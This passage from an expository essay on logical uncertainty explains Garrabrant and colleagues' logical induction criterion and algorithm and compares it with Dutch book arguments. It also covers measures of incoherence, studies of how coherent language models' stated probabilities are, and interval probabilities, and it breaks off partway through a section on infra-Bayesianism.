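Eisenstat's learner starts with a prior and conditions on every theorem it sees. Logical induction has no such prior and no fixed rule for updating one. Its foundation is a condition on the whole history of a reasoner's credences, stated in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). Roughly, no bookmaker limited to fast calculations should be able to win unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount. The paper also describes one inference method that meets the condition, a program far too slow to use, mainly to prove that a computer can meet the condition at all.

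### Two requirements from earlier work

In 2016 Garrabrant and several co-authors were working on two requirements for a reasoner that revises its credences day by day. One is about logical relations. Suppose a reasoner knows that a slow program will print a single number. It shouldn't be sure that the program will print 0 and also sure that it will print 1, even if it can't yet run the program to the end. Coherence in the limit doesn't exclude this, because the reasoner can correct both credences once the program has finished. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others therefore proposed a stricter standard, inductive coherence, which has three parts:

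- The credence in a contradiction approaches 0.
- If a fast program lists sentences, each of which provably implies the next, the credence in the nth sentence on day n converges.
- If a fast program lists triples of sentences, and exactly one sentence in each triple is provably true, the credences in the nth triple on day n approach a total of 1.

A reasoner that meets this standard is also coherent in the limit. But the standard does not specify how the reasoner should divide its credence within a triple.

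The other requirement is about frequencies, as in the credence of about 0.1 that a remote digit of pi is a 7. It is hard to state precisely, partly because the reasoner may have to make thousands of forecasts before it learns whether the first was right. If those forecasts all depend on the same digit, they will all be right or all be wrong, and even sensible credences will look bad for a while.

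MIRI presented these requirements as two separate subproblems. The criterion for logical induction implies both.

### Theorems, prices and traders

Logical induction starts with a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list of theorems each day and never withdraws one. On day n, for example, it might publish everything that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves in at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. The theory therefore does not model published proofs that later turn out to contain gaps.

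The reasoner is a second program. Each day it sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and these prices are its credences. If it prices a sentence at 75 cents, it will buy or sell any number of tickets at 75 cents each that pay $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner has to write its prices down, which separates what it already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people already know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count when there are fourteen ones.

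A trader is also a program. On day n it produces a list of orders, such as "buy three tickets on A and sell two on B". The orders may depend on all the prices up to that day, as long as small changes in the prices cause only small changes in the orders. The trader must also compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

A trader can profit without determining what a sentence means or whether it is true. For example, if A costs 40 cents and "not-not-A" costs 50, a trader can buy the first and sell the second, gaining 10 cents whether A is true or false.

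To work out how much a trader has gained, we need a set of possibilities. Call a world plausible on day n if it assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and makes all the theorems published by day n true. Let P_i(X) be the price of X on day i, and let s_i(X) be the number of tickets on X that the trader buys that day, with a negative number for sales. In a plausible world w, the trader's total gain by day n is

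Σ s_i(X) (v_w(X) − P_i(X)),

where the sum runs over all sentences X and all days i up to n, and v_w(X) is the truth value of X in w, as in de Finetti's theorem, which uses the same expression for bets made on a single day.

A trader exploits the prices if there is a limit to how much it can lose, over all days and all plausible worlds, but no limit to how much it can gain. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices. A reasoner that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

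Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. Until the deductive process publishes the theorem, the trader could still lose everything it has paid. After that, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so each new ticket brings a guaranteed gain of 50 cents. The trader exploits the prices because its possible losses stop growing while its gains grow without limit.

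A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the tickets are worth at least $10.

The ordinary Dutch book argument had trouble with bets like these because a bettor who never has to pay out loses nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by valuing the tickets in each world instead of waiting for a payout. But someone could object that money nobody can collect isn't a real loss. The criterion therefore depends, like the accuracy argument, on treating each sentence as true or false in each world, whether or not anybody finds out which.

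### How the criterion differs from the Dutch book condition

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weakening of the condition that Ramsey and de Finetti used. The two differ in several ways.

| | Dutch book condition | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Credences under test | One set, held at one time | An infinite sequence, with one set for each day |
| Permitted bookmakers | Anyone, whatever they know | Programs that work out their strategies in polynomial time |
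| Possibilities | A fixed set of worlds, usually the logically possible ones | The worlds that fit the theorems published so far |
| Forbidden outcome | A loss in every world, however small | Unlimited possible gains for a trader whose possible losses are limited |
| Result for the credences | They obey the probability axioms at once | They obey the probability axioms in the limit |

The reasoner can be uncertain about logic because logical induction changes which worlds count as possible and which bookmakers are permitted. Its plausible worlds resemble Pettigrew's personally possible worlds, because worlds that violate arithmetic remain plausible until a theorem excludes them. Dogramaci had asked for an independent fact about which worlds a person has ruled out, and here the deductive process supplies one. However, Pettigrew's norm requires credences to be an average of truth values over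 the remaining worlds at every moment, and a logical inductor may break this rule on any given day.

A trader can have the googolth digit of pi written into its program and buy tickets on that digit cheaply until the deductive process publishes the answer. If the price then rises to $1, the trader's gains stop growing, so it has not exploited the prices. In the standard Dutch book argument, a bookmaker who knew the digit could show that the bettor was incoherent, but under the logical induction criterion, knowing the digit isn't enough to show that the prices can be exploited.

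The logical induction criterion is stricter in one respect than the ban on Dutch books. A Dutch book must make money in every world, but a trader can exploit the market if its gains grow without limit in only some plausible worlds, as long as its losses are limited in all of them. The criterion therefore excludes some coherent credences, such as a permanent credence of 0 in a sentence that PA can't refute.

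Limiting traders to polynomial time is partly a matter of convenience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that this choice isn't crucial to the definition. If traders had less time, such as at most a fixed multiple of n² steps on day n, the criterion would be easier to meet, but the reasoner would learn fewer patterns. The reasoner itself may take longer than the traders. This matters because in MacFie's model, polynomial-time sellers could lose repeatedly to polynomial-time buyers who used more time.

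### Betting on sevens

A trader can correct a reasoner without knowing any answers. For example, suppose the ticket for day n pays $1 if the digit of pi at position 10ⁿ is a 7. The ticket for day 100 is about the googolth digit. (Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows much faster.) The claim on each ticket takes little time to write down, but no known method calculates the digit in time polynomial in n.

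Suppose the reasoner always prices the new ticket at 6 cents. A trader buys one, waits until the deductive process publishes the digit, and then buys the next new ticket. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, the trader spends about $60 on 1,000 tickets and collects about $100. It gains an average of 4 cents a ticket, so there is no limit to what it can win. Despite losing streaks, its losses have a limit, because it never holds more than one unsettled ticket and the frequency approaches one tenth. If the reasoner instead priced the tickets at 14 cents, another trader could sell them and make the same profit. The reasoner therefore meets the criterion only if its price approaches 10 cents.

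This trader only has to notice that 7s turn up more often than the prices imply, and the reasoner could have noticed that too. The trader's profits are therefore much better evidence of bad reasoning than the profits of a bookmaker who has to calculate the digit.

The result assumes that the digits look random to every trader. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence pseudorandom, meaning that 7s make up the same proportion, in the long run, of every infinite selection of tickets that a trader could compute, including selections that give some tickets more weight than others. Nobody has proved this for the digits of pi. If, for example, 7s are more common at positions 10ⁿ with n even, a trader can buy only those tickets, and the reasoner has to learn the finer pattern.

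This partly solves the problem MacFie and the pupil both had of choosing a class of similar questions. A logical inductor doesn't have to choose one class, because traders can bet on any pattern they can compute, and patterns that stay profitable forever eventually affect the prices. But this works only for infinite sequences. The pupil's class contains just 24 two-digit numbers, and a reasoner that misprices all of them can still be a logical inductor.

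### Building prices that no trader can exploit

The algorithm has to protect the reasoner against infinitely many traders at once, so it combines them into a single trader, the trading firm, and sets prices at which the firm can make almost nothing.

The algorithm needs a list of all polynomial-time traders, but no general method can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time. It therefore lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs a pair's program for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trades that day. The resulting list contains every polynomial-time trader and no others.

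Some traders would risk more and more money, and their losses could cancel out another trader's gains. To limit these losses, the algorithm gives each trader a copy with a budget of $1, another with a budget of $2, and so on. If a day's orders could make a copy lose more than its budget in some plausible world, the algorithm scales them all down until they can't. A trader that exploits the prices has limited losses, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original does.

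**Combining them.** The firm adds up the orders of all the copies, after multiplying those of trader k with budget $b by 2^(−k−b). For example, the first trader's $1 copy has a weight of 1/4, and the third trader's $2 copy has a weight of 1/32. Trader k joins on day k, so the firm's total orders on any day can be worked out in finite time. All the copies together can lose at most

Σ b × 2^(−k−b) = $2,

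where the sum is over all k and b. If one copy could win an unlimited amount, its weighted share would therefore eventually outweigh any losses by the others, and the firm would exploit the prices too.

**Setting the prices.** Suppose the firm consists of two traders and there is only one ticket. At price p, the first trader orders 0.6 − p tickets, with a weight of 1/2, and the second orders 0.2 − p, with a weight of 1/4. The firm's total order is 0.35 − 0.75p, which is 0 when p is about 0.47. At that price, the first trader's weighted purchases equal the second's weighted sales.

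With many tickets, the order for one can depend on the prices of the others, so the proof uses a rule that adjusts all the prices at once. The rule adds the firm's order for each ticket to that ticket's price, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys a ticket only if it costs $1 and sells one only if it costs nothing, so it can't make a profit in any world.

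Small changes in prices must produce only small changes in a trader's orders. Otherwise, a trader could buy one ticket at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any price of 50 cents or more, so it would trade at every price.

The exact prices may not be fractions, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that limits the firm's gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Over all days, the firm's gains add up to less than $1, so neither the firm nor any trader in it can exploit the prices.

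The algorithm sets prices without checking which sentences have been proved. It uses the deductive process only to control the traders' budgets, though a trader may search for proofs itself. If a trader has bought tickets on A and PA turns out to prove A, the worlds in which it would have lost that money are no longer plausible. The trader's copies can then place larger orders, which gives them more influence on later prices.

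The construction works for every computable deductive process. This makes it more impressive than a list of prices designed for one set of theorems, since the designer could have written some of the answers into the list.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 features that they or earlier writers wanted in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these features: a program can compute its credences, and no fast trader can exploit them. They then proved that suitable versions of ten others follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit any credences that lacked the desired feature.

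A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could keep making money by buying a ticket at the low price and selling it at the high one. Demski's troll made a learner's credences swing like this by choosing which theorems to prove. A troll who controls the deductive process can still move a logical inductor's prices, but he can't make them swing between two fixed levels forever.

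The limiting prices are coherent relative to PA. If PA proves that A and B exclude each other, but the price of "A or B" stays 5 cents below the sum of the prices of A and B, a trader can gain 5 cents every day by buying a ticket on "A or B" and selling one each on A and B. Mercier and colleagues proved that no computable credences are coherent over the whole of arithmetic, so each day's prices must violate the axioms somewhere, even though the limiting prices satisfy them.

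The prices can also reflect a pattern before the deductive process has proved the individual cases. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this in general, and running the program on input n takes far longer than n days. The sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and PA proves each instance. As n grows, the price of the nth instance on day n approaches $1, even though the deductive process may not prove that instance for a million more days. Otherwise, a trader could make unlimited money by repeatedly buying these sentences at a discount.

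The reasoner learns logical relations in the same way. As n grows, the day-n prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" on input n approach a total of $1, so logical inductors are inductively coherent. More generally, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices approach a total of $3, even if the reasoner can't tell which three are true.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many correct formulas without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one before finding a proof.

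Another theorem concerns calibration. Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n is about 80 cents infinitely often, and PA decides all the sentences. If the proportion of true sentences among those priced at about 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80%. This alone isn't very demanding, because a reasoner could improve its record by pricing a few obvious truths at 80 cents. A stronger theorem covers every method traders could use to select sentences. If the proportion of true sentences in the selected series converges, the average price of those sentences approaches the same number.

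This condition can fail. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the sentences in a group are all true or all false, depending on whether a very remote digit of pi is even. Each group is much larger than all the earlier ones combined, so the overall proportion of true sentences keeps swinging back and forth. A reasoner that can't calculate the digits should still price each sentence at 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price does approach 50 cents, as long as the digits look random to the traders.

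### General laws and sentences PA can't decide

If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. To see why, suppose a trader has $1 and buys one ticket when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar. If the price approached $0, the trader would buy an unlimited number of tickets, each worth $1 in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true.

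The limiting price also depends on how simple the sentence is. If the shortest program that prints the sentence has κ bits, and PA doesn't refute the sentence, its limiting price is at least C × 2^(−κ), where C is the same positive number for every sentence. When a theory has infinitely many axioms, as standard set theory does, a logical inductor still gives a positive limiting probability to all of them together, provided that they are consistent with the theory it started from. If each axiom instead had an independent probability of one half, the probability that all of them were true would be 0.

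This also allows a logical inductor to learn about the world. We can add symbols that PA doesn't mention and use them to write, for example, one sentence about the colour of each raven. The limiting prices then predict observations at least as well as Solomonoff induction, up to a constant factor.

A logical inductor therefore violates the Gaifman condition. Its price for "PA is consistent" converges to a value below $1, although PA proves every individual instance of that sentence. This is possible because a logical inductor doesn't assume the fixed set of objects from which Mercier and colleagues derived the condition. Its worlds are assignments of truth values to sentences, and the algorithm could replace each sentence that begins with "every" or "some" with a number and learn from the published theorems how those sentences are related.

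A logical inductor still comes to trust PA in a more limited way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1 as n increases. The reasoner becomes nearly certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction within any length bound of this kind, without becoming certain that PA is consistent. This is a reasonable attitude to a general law when one has only instances of it. It also avoids the problem that Sawin and Demski found for reasoners that become certain of every true law of this form.

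### Learning a proof without conditioning

Logical induction keeps conditional credences as ratios of prices, but on an early day such a ratio may exceed 1. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, the credence in A given B comes out as 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues replace any ratio above 1 with 1. They prove that if we condition the prices on B every day, the results meet the logical induction criterion for the theory that has B as an extra axiom. We can also turn a logical inductor for pure logic into one for PA by conditioning it on PA's axioms.

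But the reasoner doesn't learn proofs by conditioning. When the deductive process publishes B, the algorithm sets a new price for A that leaves the trading firm almost no profit, and this price need not equal the previous day's credence in A given B. The price of A and its conditional credence given B have the same limit, because the price of B approaches $1, but they can differ along the way. Lewis's bookmaker could therefore still win his 80 cents from a physicist who planned not to condition. The criterion only prevents a trader from making unlimited gains this way, so it allows a limited number of such losses.

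The weights on the traders are the closest thing the algorithm has to a prior. They determine how much influence each trader starts with, much as a prior determines how much evidence a hypothesis needs. But a trader's weight isn't the probability that the trader is right, because a trader isn't a hypothesis about the world. The trader that buys A and sells "not-not-A", for example, isn't betting on whether A is true.

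This freedom may help with old evidence, because the reasoner doesn't have to consider every theory from the start. But Garrabrant and colleagues call this case unclear, along with questions that have impossible premises, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false.

### No guarantee for any particular day

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its prices to 0 on day 23, or even if we change its prices on the first billion days, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a limited time. The criterion therefore permits any price on day 100 for a claim about the googolth digit of pi, so Savage's bettor can't use it to decide what to pay.

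Logical induction also doesn't answer the question that opens Garrabrant and colleagues' paper. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed number. Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, and they ask how much more confident one should be. A logical inductor could respond to the proof by raising its price for the conjecture, lowering it, or leaving it the same.

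The trader who bets on 7s may wait a very long time for answers. Suppose a proof about the digit at position N takes about N characters. On day 3 the trader buys a ticket on the 1,000th digit, and the deductive process publishes the answer on about day 1,000. The trader then buys that day's ticket, which is on the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and waits about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ days for the answer. Traders who bet on less remote digits get their answers sooner, but the theorem gives no date by which the price must be close to 10 cents.

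Like other limit-computable credences that are coherent in the limit, these prices have no computable rate of convergence, even for theorems alone. Suppose a program could tell us, for any sentence and any amount below $1, a date after which the sentence's price must stay above that amount if PA proves the sentence. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do. We would search for a proof while also searching for an amount that the price fails to exceed after the given date. If PA doesn't prove the sentence, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search would eventually succeed.

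People disagree about how serious this is. In *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, one commenter defends results about the limit as normal in theoretical computer science. On this view, logical induction is proof that one reasoner can have all these features together, and faster methods may follow for particular kinds of problem. Another commenter finds the comparison too generous, because a slow algorithm is encouraging if a faster one might exist, but here we know that no computable waiting time exists. The objection also applies to the theorems about patterns, which guarantee only that the prices will be right eventually.

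The first commenter answers that ordinary Bayesian learning has a similar limitation. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a million years, nobody can tell them apart before then. This is true, but a Bayesian can at least use a coherent prior to say how likely each hypothesis is, while a logical inductor's early prices have no such justification.

A more promising reply is to limit how much a trader can win rather than when it wins. We can calculate such a limit from the construction. The whole firm gains less than $1, and the other copies can't lose more than $2 in total, so trader k with budget $b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $1, this is $6,144. If that trader earns 4 cents on each ticket about a 7, the reasoner can underprice at most about 150,000 of the tickets the trader buys. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, the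 limit is nearly 10³¹ dollars.

The order of the list therefore matters. About a million programs are shorter than 20 bits, so if the list runs from short programs to long ones, a 20-bit trader can win more than 2^1,000,000 dollars. One commenter suggests giving each trader a weight of 2^(−length) instead. If the weights still add up to no more than 1, a 20-bit trader with a budget of $1 can win at most about $6 million. The reasoner would then learn simple patterns with far fewer mistakes, but those mistakes might still be spread over an enormous number of days.

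We also can't require a single limit on profit for all traders. A trader's program can contain any number of hard facts, and another commenter points out that every logical inductor will at some time give a very low price to some true sentence. A trader whose program contains that sentence can then multiply its money many times over. Its profit shows only that the reasoner didn't know everything, which is not a flaw in a reasoner with limited time.

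Each day's calculation is also impractically long. Garrabrant and colleagues find the prices by trying one list after another. With 100 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible lists, and the algorithm may need much finer prices. A commenter who uses logical induction in research doubts that any practical algorithm will look much like it, because fixed points are so hard to find. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", but hope it will be useful in the way Solomonoff induction has been. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction either, but many practical programs now combine the predictions of several experts and reward the accurate ones. In logical induction, the experts correct inconsistencies in a shared set of credences, and an expert can do this even if it has no predictions of its own.

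## Could an agent reason with something weaker than coherent probability?

A logical inductor's credences obey the probability axioms only in the limit, so at any finite stage they are incoherent. De Finetti's criterion classifies credences as coherent or incoherent but does not measure how serious the incoherence is. If one person rounds coherent credences to ten decimal places and another rounds them to two, both may become incoherent, but the first person's error hardly matters. Seidenfeld and colleagues use this example to argue for measuring incoherence, as they had already done in a 2012 paper. They concede to Savage that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent, and ask how an incoherent person should reason.

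### Rates of incoherence

A bookmaker can double a guaranteed profit by doubling the bets, so a measure of incoherence has to divide the profit by the amount at risk. Suppose someone has credence p in a sentence that arithmetic refutes, and pays p dollars for a ticket that would pay $1 if the sentence were true. They lose all p dollars. Dividing this loss by the most they could lose gives 1, whether p is 0.99 or 0.01.

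For cases like this, Seidenfeld and colleagues divide by the size of the stake, here $1, and call the result the neutral rate. A credence p in a constant c has a neutral rate of |c − p|. Peirce's law has the constant truth value 1, so the logic student's credence of 0.6 in it has a neutral rate of 0.4.

The measure also covers several credences at once. Suppose someone gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 to three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. A bookmaker can sell them three tickets, each paying $1 if its outcome happens, for $1.50 in total. The bookmaker will pay out $1 and keep 50 cents, which is 1/6 of the $3 total stakes.

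For a single statement that arithmetic settles, the neutral rate is the distance between the credence and the statement's truth value, 0 or 1. If Savage's bettor has a credence of 0.1 that the googolth digit of pi is a 7, his neutral rate is either 0.1 or 0.9. He can't find out which without calculating the digit, so the rate can't help him choose his first price.

It can help an incoherent person choose further prices. Suppose someone has credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and must price a ticket that pays nothing, $1 or $2 in the three cases. Weighting the payoffs by her credences gives $1.20, which Seidenfeld and colleagues call a pseudo-expectation because the weights add up to only 0.8. They prove that she can avoid raising her rate by adding part of the missing 0.2. In this case any price from $1.30 to $1.50 works, if we measure her rate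 against the most she could lose.

She can also use conditional credences without first fixing her other credences. As Seidenfeld and colleagues put it, "You don't have to be coherent to like Bayes' rule!" The bookmaker might offer a bet on the third outcome but cancel it if the second happens. Using the usual ratio, 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5), for this bet doesn't raise her rate either.

Tolerating a little incoherence also weakens the argument that a reasoner who accepts every obvious step must be logically omniscient. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a theorem by the logician Ernest Adams to reasoners who may lose up to δ of their credence at each step of a derivation. If they are certain of the premises, their doubt about the conclusion after n steps is at most nδ. With δ = 0.001, a reasoner can therefore have a credence of only 0.5 in a conclusion 500 steps away.

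This is a good description of a mathematician who has finished a long calculation and worries about a slip, but not of the pupil who wonders whether 91 is prime. She was certain of her times tables and gave probability 1/8 to "91 is not prime", which follows from them in five steps. Her probability would have to fall by an average of 0.175 at each step, and she isn't that doubtful about any of them.

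### Learning a digit of pi from random points

Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a statistician who knows that pi begins 3.14159 but not that the next digit is 2. She also knows that a square whose corners lie on a circle covers 2/π of the circle's area. Her credence that a random point in the circle lands in the square should therefore be 2/π, which is about 0.6366198. But with only five decimals of pi, she can't work out whether her credence should be above or below 0.63662, so she doesn't know whether to pay $0.63662 for a ticket that pays $1 if the point lands in the square.

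I. J. Good imagined an assistant, the "Statistician's Stooge", who sees all the data but passes on only what the statistician asks for. In this example, the Stooge draws random points in the circle and reports whether each falls in a certain region, without telling the statistician that the region is the square. To her, the region's share of the circle's area is an ordinary unknown quantity θ, and she can coherently spread her credence evenly over all values from 0 to 1.

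The Stooge draws 10¹⁶ points, and a fraction 0.63661977236 of them land in the region. Her credence that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 is then above 0.999. The Stooge knows that θ is 2/π, so he can tell her that she is at least 99.9% sure that the sixth decimal of pi is 2.

The Stooge keeps the statistician coherent by hiding from her what she is estimating. This means the Stooge, rather than the statistician, violates the principle of total evidence, which requires people to use everything they know. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that she has to tell him what to hide, and it isn't clear how she could specify exactly which mathematical facts she has overlooked.

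Under Seidenfeld and colleagues' own proposal, she doesn't need him. She knows that θ is 2/π but still spreads her credence over the values from 0 to 1, and she accepts that this is incoherent because θ is a constant. Her first estimate is 0.5, which has a neutral rate of about 0.137. She then updates on each point by Bayes's theorem. If 64 of the first 100 points land in the square, her estimate becomes 65/102, or about 0.637, and the rate falls below 0.001. An unrepresentative run of points can raise the rate again, but they prove that with probability 1 it converges to 0 and her credences concentrate on the true value.

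This approach drops the requirement that logical truths have probability 1, but the guaranteed loss per dollar staked approaches zero as the data accumulate. It needs a random experiment whose probabilities determine the answer. To find the googolth digit of pi this way, the statistician would have to estimate 2/π to about a googol decimal places. Each additional decimal place takes about 100 times as many points, so calculating the digit directly would be far quicker.

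### How coherent are language models?

We can measure incoherence without knowing the answers to the questions, as long as we know how the questions are related. Researchers have tested language models this way. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) measured incoherence as the distance from a list of credences to the nearest coherent list. For credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails, the nearest coherent list is 0.5 and 0.5, the same pair that accuracy-dominated them.

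Hess and Levine proposed using this distance to look for beliefs inside a model. A probe is a small program that reads a credence from the model's internal activity. If several probes give nearly coherent credences for a family of related statements, we might say the model has beliefs about those statements. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) later extracted coherent probabilities by imposing the axioms on models' internal representations, and suggested that models may lose information when they put probabilities into words.

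Language models often state incoherent probabilities. Coherence requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0 for any A and B. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), answers from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, deviate systematically from identities like this one, much as people's answers do. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) gives examples of models that assign a higher probability to a specific claim than to a more general claim it implies.

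The size of the problem varies widely. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Four basic ranges generate 14 events, and Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar of total stakes. (For a single constant, this is the neutral rate.)

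In one case a model assigned probability 0.4 to a fall of no more than one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 to either of the two happening. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. At these prices, a bookmaker who buys a third of a $1 ticket on each of the first two events and sells a third of a ticket on the last makes 1.1 cents whatever happens.

The guaranteed profit per dollar, averaged over 100 stock-date pairs, ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to forecast better, although accuracy varied much less than coherence. But coherence does not guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

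They used GPT-OSS-120B to study what affects coherence. When they asked about all 14 events in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared. Adding a remark such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" increased the incoherence, about tenfold for the most distracting remarks. Averaging several answers to the same question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. This resembles the fragmented minds that Elga and Rayo describe, in which different questions call up different credences. The model's answers reliably fit the relations between the events only when it saw all the questions together.

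A harder test requires a model to combine several judgements. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models records such as several news sources' reports that a factory would close, along with how often each source had been right before. One question was how likely the factory was to close. Separate questions asked how likely it was that a particular source was careful, and how likely the closure was if that source was careful or careless. In one example the correct answers satisfy

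0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307,

where 0.258 is the probability that the source is careful and 0.307 the probability that the factory will close.

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the totals implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, though this part of the study covers only 57 items. In all seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, so users can take a large gap as a sign that an answer may be unreliable, even if nobody knows the right one. A model's answers were no more coherent when it reasoned for longer about the same question.

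Such comparisons depend on the measure used. Potash uses log-odds, which treat the difference between 1% and 2% as about as serious as the difference between 33% and 50%. The bookmaker in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) trades in a market with logarithmic prices, which is also especially sensitive to errors near 0 and 1. Andrews and Sarkar's measure treats a gap of one percentage point the same at every probability.

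*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalizing a model during training by the size of the best Dutch book against it. Dragonevskiy gives a reason why ordinary training may not be enough. Suppose half the training texts assert a claim and half deny it, and the two halves tend to differ in style. A program that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of, say, 0.6 when a question is in one style and 0.4 when it is in the other. A bookmaker can then buy a ticket on the claim from the program for 40 cents and sell it back for 60. More text of the same kind wouldn't change this, because the program already predicts correctly what each kind of author would write.

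Dragonevskiy trained small models against such bookmakers and cut the guaranteed loss on statements and their negations about a hundredfold. But half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a term rewarding calibration. A larger model became almost perfectly coherent but was also almost certain of its answers to most questions, so a model can become coherent by becoming certain, whether or not it is right.

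These experiments mostly involve relations that a person can see in one or two steps. Testing full coherence is much harder. Even if the sentences are related only by "and", "or" and "not", it is NP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve SAT quickly. A low score on 14 questions about a stock therefore doesn't show how a model handles long chains of reasoning.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* comes closer to mathematics, though it tests calibration rather than coherence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then give a probability of success for each. The model was highly overconfident, although it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it settled. These probabilities are about its own success, not whether the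 conjectures are true.

### Intervals and sets of probabilities

Cox's theorem assumes that every plausibility is a single number. George Boole, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubted in 1854 that the strength of an expectation, as a feeling, could be measured on any numerical scale. If the bettor has no idea about the googolth digit of pi, making him choose between 0.1 and 0.11 seems artificial. He could instead name one price at which he will buy a ticket and a higher price at which he will sell it, and refuse to trade in between.

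According to Seidenfeld and colleagues, C. A. B. Smith showed in 1961 that a bookmaker can't make a sure profit from someone whose buying and selling prices are the lowest and highest values in a convex set of coherent probabilities. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.) Dragonevskiy restates a related result by the statistician Peter Walley, which is that a list of intervals avoids a sure loss exactly when some coherent credence function has values within all of them.

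Intervals alone don't remove logical omniscience. Every function that is coherent relative to PA gives probability 1 to "the sixth decimal of pi is 2", so the lowest and highest values in any set of such functions are both 1.

Suppose the bettor tries to choose his intervals without a set. For each digit from 0 to 9, he offers to sell for 30 cents a ticket that pays $1 if that digit is the googolth digit of pi. Arithmetic determines which ticket will pay, and he is certain to lose 70 cents by selling that one. To be safe, he must charge $1 for it, and because he doesn't know which one it is, he must charge $1 for each of the ten. In the same way, he must refuse to pay anything for any of them. He is left with the interval from 0 to 1 for every digit, which is safe but doesn't reflect his reasonable opinion that the ten digits are about equally likely.

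Intervals work better if we first choose a set of possibilities that allows for logical ignorance, such as Pettigrew's personally possible worlds. The range from 0.4 to 0.7 for a person who had just noticed that C meant "A or B" was such an interval. We can then use an interval to distinguish a person who has no opinion from one who thinks the considerations balance, but the logical uncertainty is possible because of the choice of worlds, not the interval.

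### Infra-Bayesianism

People who use sets of probabilities can also lose money when they learn something. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads and the googolth digit is odd, or if the coin lands tails and the digit is even. The bettor has no opinion about the digit, so his set contains every credence p in "odd" from 0 to 1. All of them value the ticket at

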